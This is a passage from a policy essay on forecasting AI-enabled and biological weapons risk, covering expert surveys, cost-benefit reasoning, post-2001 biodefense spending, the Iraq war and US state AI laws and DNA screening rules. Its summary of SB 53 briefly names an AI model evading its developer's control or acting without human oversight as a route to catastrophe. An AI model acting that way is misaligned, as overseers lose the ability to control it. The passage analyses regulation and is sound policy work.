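The main advantage of such a model is that people can use it to find where they disagree. Someone who thinks tacit knowledge is a major barrier will lower the share who could make a virus, while someone who thinks terrorists prefer bombs will lower the share who would try. Trials like Active Site's can test the share who could make a virus, even if nobody can test the final figure. Righetti's higher estimate depends on models reaching thresholds that the mid-2025 models did not reach in that trial, so it is not an estimate of the danger in 2025.

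Righetti also shows how hard it is to preserve a hedge when repeating a forecast. In a review of earlier forecasts, Lugar's "as high as 50%" is reported as an estimate of 50%.

### When every risk is likely

Experts can also make forecasts using the Delphi method, in which they make estimates separately, see or discuss one another's answers, and then revise their own. In a Delphi study published in 2026, experts gave high probabilities to all 24 AI risks they considered.

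They may have been right, since 24 bad things can all be likely. But such answers don't help much in deciding which risk to deal with first. A good forecast has to be well calibrated and also separate likely events from unlikely ones. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

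Lugar's survey had a similar weakness. A nuclear explosion is far harder to arrange than a chemical attack, yet the experts' average estimates of the chance of each within five years were 16.4% and 20.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Booker and colleagues reconstructed the individual answers from the survey's charts and found that the type of weapon and the length of time together explained only 8% of the variation. Most of the rest presumably came from differences between the experts, whose answers may have reflected their general level of worry more than their judgment of any particular weapon.

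The 24 high probabilities could have a similar cause, but vague descriptions would also produce them, because almost any broadly worded harm will happen somewhere, to some degree. Researchers could check which explanation is right by mixing in a few clearly remote risks and seeing whether the experts rate those highly too.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful Delphi procedure. Before the experts start, the organisers give them precisely worded questions, forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, because specialists may have little practice with probabilities. Superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. This should reduce careless answers, but it does not let the experts learn from forecasts that turned out wrong, as weather forecasters do.

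### Warnings that resolve within days

Cybersecurity specialists get that experience much more often. Suppose the developers of a widely used programming language release a fix for a critical flaw, and specialists warn that attackers will use AI to exploit the flaw before website owners can install the fix.

The specialists could have at least a partial answer within days. If attackers broke into a few servers in the first week but nobody reported large-scale attacks, a forecast that someone would exploit the flaw that week would be right, but a forecast of mass attacks would apparently be wrong.

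Such a result would not prove that the warning was exaggerated, because some website owners might have prevented attacks by limiting access to their sites until they had installed the fix. Warnings about biological weapons can also look mistaken because people acted on them, but cybersecurity has many more cases to compare. If a company gives each of 100 new flaws a 10% chance of mass exploitation and attackers exploit 30 of them, the company will know that its forecasts are too low.

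Someone with a good record of forecasting software flaws may not forecast epidemics reliably, but they deserve more trust than a forecaster who has never checked their probabilities against actual outcomes.

### How to make a forecast that people can score

The commission could have made its 2008 forecast much more useful just by wording it more precisely. For example, it could have given a 60% chance that by 31 December 2013 someone other than a government would kill at least 100 people through the toxic, infectious or radioactive effects of a weapon, according to a named database. The number, the date and the rule for deciding the result would have prevented the argument about chlorine. Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate did include a date.

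Forecasts also need to be recorded precisely enough to distinguish between small probabilities. Lugar's charts put every answer above zero and below 10% into a single group, so they would have hidden the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range as well as a single figure, and recording how they reached it. They also wanted the individual answers, which Lugar did not publish. Even anonymous answers would have let researchers check whether the experts most worried about one weapon were the most worried about all of them.

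Since the catastrophe may never happen, forecasters need to predict earlier steps toward it. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results if Active Site repeated its trial. After seeing the first result, the panel expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, which is very confident for a group that had just been wrong by a factor of five. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held the first novices back, so the success rate in a repeat could easily be higher than the panel expected.

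Success on these intermediate questions should carry some weight, but perhaps not much. The 15 people who had predicted the trial and related results most accurately put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. After learning the results, they lowered their estimate to 0.10%. Nobody knows whether their skill at predicting a laboratory trial extends to predicting an epidemic.

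A laboratory trial cannot show how many people want to carry out a biological attack. Forecasters could test their views on this by predicting how many people will be charged with trying to make a biological weapon in the coming year, and how many of them will have used AI.

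## What do overstatement and understatement cost?

Forecasters may never agree on whether the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%. How much their disagreement matters depends on the response a government is considering and how much it would cost.

### When a disputed number matters

On average, a protective measure pays for itself if

*p × L × r > C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of the harm, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* is what the measure costs each year. The measure breaks even when *p* equals *C* divided by *L × r*.

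Suppose a measure costs $500 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. It breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.5%. If the risk is 0.3%, the measure prevents an average of $300 million in losses a year, which is less than it costs. If the risk is 1.5%, it prevents $1.5 billion, or three times its cost. Legislators considering this measure need to know which risk forecast is better.

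If the same measure cost $50 million, it would break even at 0.05% and easily justify its cost at both figures. Legislators could vote for it without deciding which forecasters were right. To reject it, they would have to side with the least worried forecasters, such as the quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel who put the risk at 0.005% or less.

The other numbers in the rule can be just as uncertain. At a risk of 0.3%, the $500 million measure would be worth its cost if it removed a fifth of the risk instead of a tenth, but people rarely have good evidence about how much of a risk a measure would remove. The cost has to include side effects, and a measure may have benefits unrelated to the original danger. A government might also reasonably pay somewhat more than the rule allows to avoid a catastrophe, just as people insure their houses even though premiums exceed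 the average payout.

*Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (Meltzer, 2003) applied similar reasoning to a real decision. Meltzer, who worked at the CDC, compared a person's risk of catching smallpox in an attack with the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. Even with a one-in-ten chance of an attack that initially infected 1,000 people, the average American was more likely to be seriously harmed by the vaccine than to catch smallpox. But a member of an outbreak investigation team, who might have a 40% chance of meeting an infectious patient, should accept the vaccine if the chance of an attack was greater than 1 in 16,000. Experts who disagreed widely about the threat could therefore have agreed to vaccinate the investigators but not the general public.

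### Thirty billion dollars

Within four years of the September 2001 attacks, Congress provided almost $30 billion to counter bioterrorism. It did so with virtually no analysis of the threat, according to the foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 monograph. Civilian spending alone rose from $414 million in 2001 to an estimated $7.5 billion in 2005.

If the 2005 spending halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it would break even at a yearly risk of 1.5%. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the yearly risk would have to be 7.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the quiet decades before and since. Without a threat assessment, Congress could not know whether it was spending too much.

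Exaggerated warnings are only partly to blame for this spending. Leitenberg attributes the increase mainly to the attacks of 11 September, although the hijackers used no biological weapon. He also thinks Congress might have spent much less if it had known for certain that the anthrax in the letters came from an American professional. The warnings of the 1990s probably shaped how the government spent the money, because officials already had plans and programmes for a biological attack when Congress became willing to pay for them.

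The boom in biodefense funding drew researchers away from other diseases. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases awarded 33 grants between 1996 and 2000 for work on six bacteria that officials considered likely weapons, and 497 between 2001 and 2004. Over roughly the same period, its grants for most other microbes, including those that cause tuberculosis and AIDS, fell by 20% to 50%.

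Leitenberg also blames the focus on bioterrorism for slow preparation against pandemic influenza. GAO had urged the health department in 2000 to finish a national plan, and in May 2005 the plan was still a draft. If he is right, overstating one danger led the government to neglect another that was much more likely. But the plan was already late in 2000, before the boom began, so the focus on bioterrorism cannot be the whole explanation.

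Sherman (2007), in *Avoiding the Plague*, agreed that some people had exaggerated how easily terrorists could acquire and use biological weapons, and that the rapid growth in spending had brought waste. But he thought the government could usefully spend another $1 billion to $5 billion a year, mainly on drugs that work against many germs. He also found the existing money badly distributed. Of about $8 billion in 2007, only $146 million, less than 2%, went towards non-military efforts to stop terrorists from getting biological weapons. A government can overspend on a danger and still neglect the cheapest ways to reduce it.

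Some of the money improved public health. In 1998, only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a public health laboratory built to biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels. By March 2009, all 50 states had one, GAO reported. These laboratories handle natural threats such as West Nile virus and avian influenza as well as anthrax. The government also paid for 13 regional and two national research laboratories, which planners intended to help in natural epidemics too, according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*.

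Leitenberg is unimpressed by such "spin-off" benefits, because the government could buy them directly for a fraction of the price. He is surely right about the price, but his argument assumes that Congress would have paid for public health without the fear of terrorism. Health departments were still using rotary telephones in 1998, which suggests that it would not have.

### More laboratories, more insiders

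The new laboratories also created risks. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) describes an expansion that began as an emergency response to the anthrax letters. Each agency decided what it needed, but nobody worked out how many laboratories the country needed. The number of level 3 laboratories registered with the CDC to handle the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, and their workforce also grew.

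If the FBI was right that a government biodefence researcher sent the letters, the government responded by giving many more people the kind of access that made the attack possible. More laboratories also mean more chances for an accident. If, for illustration, each laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 4% a year with 415 laboratories and about 13% with 1,362.

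The White House science office disputed both that the number of laboratories had grown and that growth had increased the overall risk, according to *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. GAO replied that the total risk can rise even if each laboratory is as safe as before. That is correct if the new laboratories do additional work, but less clearly so if they take over work from older, less safe ones. GAO also conceded that the official register was incomplete, and a "laboratory" on it can be one room or a whole suite.

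Terrorism explains only part of the growth in high-containment laboratories. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) attributes a later increase to natural outbreaks, including Ebola and COVID-19. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that there were more laboratories than in 2009 and that still no agency knew how many the country needed. GAO had asked the White House to put a single body in charge of finding out, and the White House disagreed.

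Biodefence research can also alarm other governments. In the late 1990s, the CIA studied a Soviet biological bomblet by having a model of it built and tested. One of the agency's advisers pointed out that if another country did the same, the United States would treat it as proof of an offensive programme. Leitenberg and Tucker both feared that the much larger programme after 2001 would encourage other states to start or expand their own. The danger is plausible, but neither could point to a foreign weapons programme that American biodefence had caused.

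### The smallpox campaign

On 13 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer Americans a vaccine against smallpox, a disease eradicated more than twenty years earlier. Officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state might have obtained the virus.

The target had grown quickly. In June 2002, the government's advisers on immunisation recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people who would respond to an outbreak. By October, they were recommending 500,000. Their chairman admitted that this was a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on about 100 workers in each of the country's 5,100 acute-care hospitals. The president's plan covered those 500,000 first, then up to 10 million emergency and health workers, and finally any member of the public who insisted.

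By the end of 2003, only 39,213 civilian health workers had received the smallpox vaccine, according to CDC's *Adverse Events Following Civilian Smallpox Vaccination*. That was about 8% of the target for the first phase.

*Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* (Casey, Iskander and colleagues, 2005) counted 100 serious illnesses among the first 37,901 people vaccinated. Of these, 85 led to hospital stays, and three people died. The study does not show that the vaccine caused the deaths, because doctors report illnesses that follow a vaccination whether or not the vaccine caused them.

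Two of the deaths were from heart attacks, and most of the volunteers were over 40. CIDRAP's *Study shows few serious problems among smallpox vaccinees* (2005) reported that heart attacks and angina did not seem to be more common among the volunteers than among similar unvaccinated people. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) found no increase in cardiac deaths after more than six million New Yorkers were vaccinated during an outbreak. The evidence that the vaccine could inflame the heart was stronger, since vaccinated soldiers developed heart inflammation significantly more often than unvaccinated ones.

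The campaign probably did more harm by taking staff away from other work. In a survey of local health agencies in March 2003, 79% reported that it had set back their other preparations for bioterrorism. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* also describes delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics, and a county that had to fight a tuberculosis outbreak after the campaign had drained its resources.

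Fear of an attack clearly caused the campaign, but the president did not exaggerate the threat in his announcement. He said several times that the government had no information that an attack was imminent. But his plan made little sense if the danger was as low as he implied. Health workers were willing to take a known risk for a good reason, but nobody gave them one. The head of one hospital system wondered whether the government was hiding evidence of something worse.

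### The war in Iraq

In March 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. The Bush administration justified the war mainly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. A month earlier, Secretary of State Colin Powell had held up a small vial at the United Nations to show how little anthrax could cause havoc, much as Cohen had held up his bag of sugar. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

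The Iraq war is by far the greatest harm that anyone could blame on overstated weapons claims, but the claims were not its only cause. Some senior officials wanted to attack Iraq immediately after 11 September, before the anthrax letters came to light. Nuclear weapons were at least as prominent as biological weapons in the public case for war. Still, it is hard to imagine Congress authorising the invasion if members had believed Iraq had no such weapons.

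The connection with the bioterrorism scare of the 1990s is looser. The administration relied on false reports from defectors. Suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden a biological programme until 1995, but the conclusion was wrong. The earlier scare may have made the claim that Iraq would arm terrorists sound more familiar, and the letters seemed to prove that terrorists were already using such weapons.

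The war also increased the danger it was supposed to remove. Al-Qaida in Iraq, which grew out of the fighting, set off the chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007.

### A memo about yogurt

The best evidence on whether Western alarm gave terrorists the idea of using chemical and biological weapons is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaida's military chief. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American invasion. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes from it at length. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaida had learned of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying in public about how simple they were to make. The next month, he and Atef started a chemical and biological programme, code-named Yogurt, with a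 budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Leitenberg thinks the "enemy" Zawahiri meant was Cohen, who had held up his bag of sugar on television seventeen months earlier. Searchers in Afghanistan reportedly found a photograph of that appearance. Pita and Gunaratna say only that Zawahiri was "possibly" referring to Cohen.

President Clinton had tried to avoid a similar mistake. He told the 9/11 Commission that he had deliberately said little about bin Laden in his speeches so as not to raise bin Laden's standing. Instead, he concentrated on terrorists in general and on chemical and biological weapons. But if Zawahiri's account is accurate, American officials were drawing terrorists' attention to those weapons.

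There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on one sentence in a memo. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaida had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the structure it formalised in the early 1990s, well before Cohen's broadcast. Former CIA director George Tenet dated the group's interest to the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995. Harmouch (2026) also describes a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden presented as a religious duty. Zawahiri had just read a book on the subject and was trying to win support for a project, so he may have simplified the history.

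These accounts could all be roughly true if al-Qaida's leaders first wanted nuclear or chemical weapons and American alarm then drew their attention to germs. In that case, the alarm affected which weapon they chose more than whether they wanted to kill on a large scale. It may even have set al-Qaida back. According to the memo, germ weapons were simple to make, yet within months Zawahiri complained that an early effort to make a nerve agent had wasted time and money. Al-Qaida failed, but officials who exaggerate how easy a weapon is to make could encourage a more capable group.

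### Do people stop listening?

People often warn that exaggeration makes the public lose trust and ignore later warnings about real dangers. The smallpox vaccination campaign provides some support for this. HealthDay (2005) reported that Brian Strom, who chaired the committee that reviewed the campaign, said it had damaged the credibility of federal health officials. In the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the committee attributed the problem mostly to secrecy. The CDC normally explained the science behind its advice, but this time it apparently could not. The government had made a similar mistake in 1976, when it vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. But the committee did not measure whether people who lost trust in 2003 ignored later advice.

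Weather warnings allow a better test because there are so many, and the results are mixed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in 1996 but missed it, and found that false alarms had little influence on people's decisions about whether to leave. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, however, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms. The results may differ because hurricane evacuations are rare and people discuss them for days, whereas tornado warnings are frequent and leave only minutes to decide.

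Both results may be poor guides to bioterrorism. People learn within the hour if a tornado warning was false, but a warning that an attack is a matter of "not if but when" has no deadline, so it can never be proved false. Vague warnings may therefore damage a speaker's reputation less than precise ones, which gives officials a reason to stay vague even though precise warnings are more useful.

The claims about Iraq were specific enough to be proved wrong, and they did lasting damage. In August 2013, after the sarin attack on Ghouta, the British government asked Parliament to support military action against Syria in principle. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged in the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and Parliament voted against the government. Members had other reasons to refuse, including doubts about what air strikes would achieve. But many also distrusted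 the intelligence, even though it was much better founded than the claims about Iraq. We would expect this if false alarms make people less willing to believe later warnings.

### The cost of being unprepared

When an anthrax letter reached the Senate in October 2001, staff there quickly received antibiotics. But health officials had underestimated the danger to postal workers, believing that a sealed envelope would not harm them, so the Washington centre that had sorted the letter stayed open for several more days. Two of its workers were among the five people the letters killed.

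Some of the warnings of the 1990s were exaggerated, but the country would have been worse off without them. They led the government to buy drugs for a national stockpile, which Clinton had proposed after his 1998 roundtable, and thousands of people who might have inhaled anthrax later received antibiotics from it. Nobody knows how many of them would have fallen ill without the drugs.

COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, was a far larger failure. In the spring of 2020, hospitals ran so short of masks that nurses reused them for days. The federal government had handed out most of its stock of the best masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced it.

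Thirteen years before COVID-19 reached the United States, Sherman recommended that the government encourage every household to buy two masks per person and that it stockpile at least as many itself, at a total cost of $100 million to $600 million. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, a base rate of about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. If the masks lasted five years and a pandemic would cost the country $1 trillion, then by the rule, spending $600 million on them would have paid off even if they prevented only half of one percent of the loss. Sherman was writing about bioterrorism, but a government that bought the masks for that reason would still have had them in 2020.

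It is difficult to say how many deaths better preparation would have prevented. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world. Having laboratories and plans evidently did not guarantee a good response. Officials had heard influenza specialists predict a pandemic for decades, but they failed to keep paying for protection once the fear passed.

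### A model that nobody can recall

Underestimating an AI model's danger can be especially harmful when the developer releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall the copies or repair their safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can add a safeguard later if a new test shows that the model needs one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model adds $200 million a year to the expected losses from attacks, and that researchers will need six months to find out. If a company hosts the model, it can fix the problem after six months, when a dangerous model would have added $100 million in expected losses. Multiplied by the 10% chance, this gives an average cost of $10 million. If the company instead releases the model and people use copies of it for ten years, the average cost is $200 million, or twenty times as much. These numbers are invented,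 and the hosted model would do more damage if the company's safeguards didn't work. But the example shows why a small probability of harm deserves more attention before a release than before a decision the company can reverse.

Waiting would also deprive outside researchers of a model they could examine freely, which some of them would have used to find weaknesses and build defences. It achieves little if a rival is about to release an equally capable model, and if the rival is six months behind, it gives at most six months of protection. The case for waiting is strongest for the most capable models, which have no equivalent that people can already download.

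### Which mistake is worse?

People who want stronger precautions often argue that it is better to be safe than sorry. In the first example, they would be right, because understating the risk costs five times as much as overstating it. If the true risk is 0.3% and a government acts as if it were 1.5%, it spends $500 million a year to prevent $300 million in losses, for a net loss of $200 million. If the true risk is 1.5% and the government does nothing because it believes the figure is 0.3%, it forgoes a net gain of $1 billion a year.

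The answer changes if the measure costs $1.4 billion a year. Overstatement then wastes $1.1 billion, while understatement forgoes a gain of only $100 million. Overstatement does more damage when the response is expensive, as in Iraq, and understatement does more when protection is cheap, as with Sherman's masks.

| | Measure costs $500 million a year | Measure costs $1.4 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
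| Yearly cost of acting on 1.5% when the risk is 0.3% | $200 million | $1.1 billion |
| Yearly cost of doing nothing on 0.3% when the risk is 1.5% | $1 billion | $100 million |

It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. A developer who wrongly delays a release can publish the model later, and Congress can cut a budget that turns out to be too large. But some responses to exaggerated fears can't be undone, just as a released model can't be recalled. Nobody could reverse the invasion of Iraq, and a scientist who has learned to work with anthrax keeps the skill after the grant runs out.

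Overstatement and understatement also harm different people. The $30 billion came to about $100 for each American, too little for most taxpayers to notice. People with tuberculosis, whose disease lost research grants, had a stronger grievance, but they could not know which treatment they had missed. Iraqi civilians suffered the most from the false claims about their country's weapons and had no say in the American debate. When officials understate a danger, the harm falls on the people closest to it, such as the postal workers in Washington, and in an epidemic it spreads to countries that had no part in the decision.

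Officials have more reason to fear understating a danger than overstating it. After an attack, investigators will ask who ignored the warnings, while an official who spends too much preparing for an attack that never comes can say that the spending prevented it. This should push governments towards overstatement, and may have done so after 2001. But once a danger has been out of the news for a few years, hardly anyone blames an official for failing to replace a stockpile of masks.

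## What do the claims become in law?

To turn a warning about AI and weapons into law, legislators have to decide which systems to cover, how much harm counts as a catastrophe and what companies must do. Each choice rests on an assumption about the danger, which sometimes goes beyond what researchers had established.

### From one executive order to the next

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that were good at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order's first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the time, the public evidence for this claim about uplift was little more than the MIT classroom exercise.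 Biden required companies to report on models of this type, but he did not declare that any existing model could lower that barrier.

Officials needed a simple way to decide which models to cover and chose computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers can estimate computing power before training begins, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The drug-design software that listed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 almost certainly used far less than either threshold.

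The order also called for rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which would apply whether or not the buyer had used AI. The White House science office (OSTP) wrote these rules as the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Agencies that fund research were to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework's screening practices.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. In May he signed Executive Order 14292, mainly about dangerous pathogen research, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the DNA framework and called for legislative proposals within 180 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed the call for legislation, because rules attached to research grants do not reach laboratories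 without grants. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan also called for stricter DNA screening, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Within two years, the government had presented the same safeguard as AI policy, then as laboratory safety, then as AI policy again.

The 90 days ran out in August 2025. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late and about four months after Senator Ossoff had written to ask where it was. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must

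- run orders above a minimum length through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check who their customers are;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole institution.

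The new policy is much stricter than the 2024 framework but still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's reporting, describes how American specialists reacted. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. A later president could also revise the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

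### California tries twice

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if an AI model had "caused or materially enabled" them. The definition also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

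Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He complained that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later, he signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53.

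The legislature's findings in SB 53 are more careful than most headlines about AI weapons. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states that "there is concern that" advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including biological attacks, unless companies develop the systems carefully. Legislators did not claim that any system already had such capabilities.

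They defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Another is giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing any of the four kinds of weapon named in Biden's order.

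### New York and Illinois follow

New York's RAISE Act changed in much the same way as California's legislation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If someone else caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if that person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53.

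Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is almost word for word the same as California's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

| | Harm that counts | Role of the model in a weapons case | Main duties |
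|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage from some other causes | "Caused or materially enabled" the harm | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at "unreasonable risk" |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Expert-level assistance" | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, report incidents within 15 days |
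| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with reports within 72 hours and yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states. Companies benefit from following one definition of catastrophic risk instead of three, but if California chose the wrong definition, New York and Illinois have copied the mistake. The California and Illinois laws also keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. California's technology department must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but it does not have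 to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### When does help with a weapon count?

A model can give expert-level answers without creating a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on SecureBio's test, but the company would still have to ask whether such answers would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Active Site's laboratory trial is better evidence of that than any written test.

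Summaries of the law can lose this distinction, and so amplify a claim even after it has become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary joins the casualties and the expert-level assistance with "or", although the statute requires both. Someone who relied on the summary would think that the law treats any expert-level help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk, however unlikely it is to hurt anyone.

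California's law also includes the comparison that journalists most often leave out, since information from a model does not count if the public can also get it "in a substantially similar form" without using such a model. This resembles a test of uplift, but it compares texts rather than people's performance. Suppose a model combines facts from a hundred published papers to explain why one person's experiment failed. The explanation may not be public even though every fact in it is, and lawyers could argue at length over whether its form is "substantially similar".

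The law leaves most of the measuring to the companies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

Another provision bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This applies in principle to a company that exaggerates a danger to advertise its product as well as to one that hides a danger, but exaggeration would be hard to prove because the company could usually point to uncertainty about the danger.

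Illinois added outside auditors, whom the companies pay. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits as "safety audits of frontier AI models", but the bill calls for an audit of the developer's compliance. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework set the threshold for danger too high. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), companies that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

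### A bill that never mentions AI

Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in January 2026. The bill would extend DNA screening to the whole American market. It would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines for making them, to people in the United States, whether or not the buyer has a federal grant.

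The Commerce Department would have a year to write the regulations. Suppliers would then have to

- screen for every "sequence of concern" on a list that the department maintains, giving priority to sequences that could create a pandemic pathogen;
- verify each customer's identity and legitimacy;
- be able to submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy;
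- pass audits, including unannounced tests in which inspectors pose as dangerous customers or otherwise try to defeat the screening.

A supplier that failed would get a grace period and could then lose its certification. The attorney general could also sue for up to $500,000 in damages from an individual and $750,000 from a company. To limit the burden on researchers, universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The bill as introduced does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records of their orders, although the signatories of the June open letter wanted this and the November policy now requires it of certified suppliers.

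The bill never mentions artificial intelligence. In their findings, the sponsors cite the growing sophistication and availability of DNA synthesis and "the ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences". Like California's legislators, they kept the claim hedged, writing that these developments together "may increase the risk" that someone will develop and use a new pathogen.

This supports the open letter's claim that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. The history of screening supports it too. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening efforts to researchers' synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Companies were developing screening software by the mid-2000s, long before ChatGPT.

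However, AI does affect how well screening will work. CSIS warns that lists of known dangers will probably miss future AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing on them. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, acknowledges in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that screening could become less robust than it had hoped, and says it would give screening lower priority if necessary. In the break-even calculation, AI could make screening more valuable by raising the chance of an attack, and less valuable by reducing the share of attacks that screening stops.

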